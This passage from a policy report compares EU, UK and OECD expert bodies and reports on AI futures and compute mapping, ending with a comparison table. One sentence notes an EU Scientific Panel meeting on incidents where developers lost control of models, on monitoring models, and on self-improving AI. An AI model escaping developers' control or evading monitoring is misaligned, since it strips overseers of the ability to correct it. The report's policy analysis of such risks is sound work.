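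Staffing has grown, but not to the 100 people the drafters wanted in the AI safety unit. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the 140 staff in the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A foresight team of five would take an eighth of those 40 if it had to come from existing staff.

The AI Office could find out how much compute the largest training run of 2026 used by asking a handful of companies, while others mapping compute cannot learn this from public data. Companies must answer its requests for information from August 2026, when its full enforcement powers were due to begin, and the technical documentation that the Act requires covers the compute used to train a model.

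Confidentiality rules would probably prevent it from publishing a single company's figure. It might still be able to publish the size of the year's largest run, rounded to the nearest factor of two, without naming the company. That would be enough to tell the low path from the high path in 2027, when they differ by more than a factor of six.

### The EU's three expert bodies

The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum for two-year terms in June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The Expert Forum on Frontier AI had first met in April.

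The Scientific Panel is the most technical of the three. Its 60 members advise the AI Office and national authorities on systemic risks, which models to classify as having such risks, and how to test models. According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research and civil society. They serve in a personal capacity, sign a declaration of confidentiality and publish their interests. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel, though members need not be EU citizens.

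The panel can also alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. Under the Act, an alert requires either a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or a model that meets the conditions for systemic risk. A member worried about what models might do on the high path in 2029 could raise the concern as advice, but would have no existing model to name in an alert.

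Some of the panel's members have the right skills for a compute map. Its listed fields include risk assessment, capability testing and the measurement of compute, and Marius Hobbhahn, a member, co-wrote the benchmark forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, on whether people can monitor what models do, and on AI that improves itself. Self-improving AI could change a forecast more than the choice of compute path, so the panel would be a natural place to examine it, but the panel's published remit does not include producing forecasts or scenarios.

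Civil society has a formal seat on the Advisory Forum, alongside industry, start-ups, academia and think tanks. The Forum advises the Commission on a broad range of issues under the Act and held its second meeting on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Its members could help a unit list harms, but they represent organisations with a stake in the law and could not stand in for front-line staff or the public.

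The Expert Forum on Frontier AI comes closest to discussing compute and the future together, but its purpose is to inform a European Commission initiative to make Europe more competitive, sovereign and secure in frontier AI. The call for members, *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* (European Commission, 2026), was aimed in particular at European AI developers, investors and industrial companies. Academics, think tanks and national governments also take part.

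The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the views of more than 100 experts and names computing infrastructure and energy as the most urgent priorities for the next two years. The experts also considered where AI was heading and thought the next one or two years could be decisive for Europe. They asked how Europe could get more compute, not what would follow from different amounts of it.

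The format left little time to work through alternatives. The first meeting was scheduled for four and a half hours online, or less than three minutes each for 100 people, although experts also submitted written statements. The AI Office plans targeted workshops, one of which could work through the consequences of a single compute path.

### The UK, the OECD and the International AI Safety Report

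The UK government produced the set of scenarios that most resembles a map. Around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, its Government Office for Science, working with outside experts, described five possible versions of 2030. The scenarios differ in how capable AI is, who controls it and what limits access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries relate to each other.

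Each scenario combines the five differently and describes the problems that follow. In one, moderately capable systems are widely available, and criminals use tools built for fraud and other misuse. In another, companies use capable but narrower systems to automate work, and the public turns against them. In a third, investors are disappointed with AI.

Compute is not one of the five variables, though a shortage of chips could be among the limits on access. The scenarios start from a level of capability, so officials cannot tell from chip orders which scenario is becoming more likely. The Centre for Future Generations' 2025 study has the same limitation. A foresight unit could reuse the UK's accounts of harm and add its own estimates of when each compute path would reach each level of capability.

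The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has an Expert Group on AI Futures whose members come from governments, companies, universities and civil society. In its first year, the group identified and prioritised more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy needs (OECD, 2025). It also developed scenarios, which the OECD used to prepare a meeting of its Global Strategy Group on the future of AI governance. The expert group then planned to study particular priorities in smaller subgroups.

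A single overall ranking cannot show officials which priorities hold across different scenarios. For example, cyberattacks might rank third overall, but first if capable models were free to download by 2028, and tenth if progress stalled and defenders caught up.

In 2026 the OECD also published *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*, with four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios are defined by the pace of progress, which depends only partly on compute, and they focus on what AI could do rather than on the harm it might cause.

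The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on the widest group of contributors, with more than 100 independent experts and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and by international organisations including the EU, the OECD and the UN. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is also a member of the EU's Scientific Panel, so a foresight unit should not treat the report and the Scientific Panel as fully independent sources.

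That report reviews the existing evidence, including on growth in compute, and considers how progress to 2030 could slow, continue or speed up. It then groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. A foresight unit could start from this list and the evidence summarised for each risk, but it would still have to work out how the likelihood or severity of each risk changes between compute paths.

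| Exercise | Who takes part | Is compute a variable? | Are risks mapped for each scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juijn's proposal (2024) | A foresight unit, academics and civil society | Yes, as training budgets and inference capacity | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | AI companies, which may consult outsiders | No, though companies may forecast compute trends | No, companies assess the risks of each model |
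| EU Scientific Panel | 60 experts, mostly academics | No, though some members work on measuring compute | No |
| EU Advisory Forum | Industry, start-ups, academia, think tanks and civil society | No | No |
| EU Expert Forum on Frontier AI | Over 100 experts, with an emphasis on European industry and investors | No, compute is something for Europe to acquire | No |
| UK scenarios for 2030 | A government office and outside experts | No, capability is the starting point | Yes, in narrative form |
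| OECD work on AI futures | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | No, the four 2026 scenarios vary the pace of progress | No, the expert group ranked one list |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Over 100 experts and an international advisory panel | No, the report reviews compute as a trend | No, it organises risks by type |
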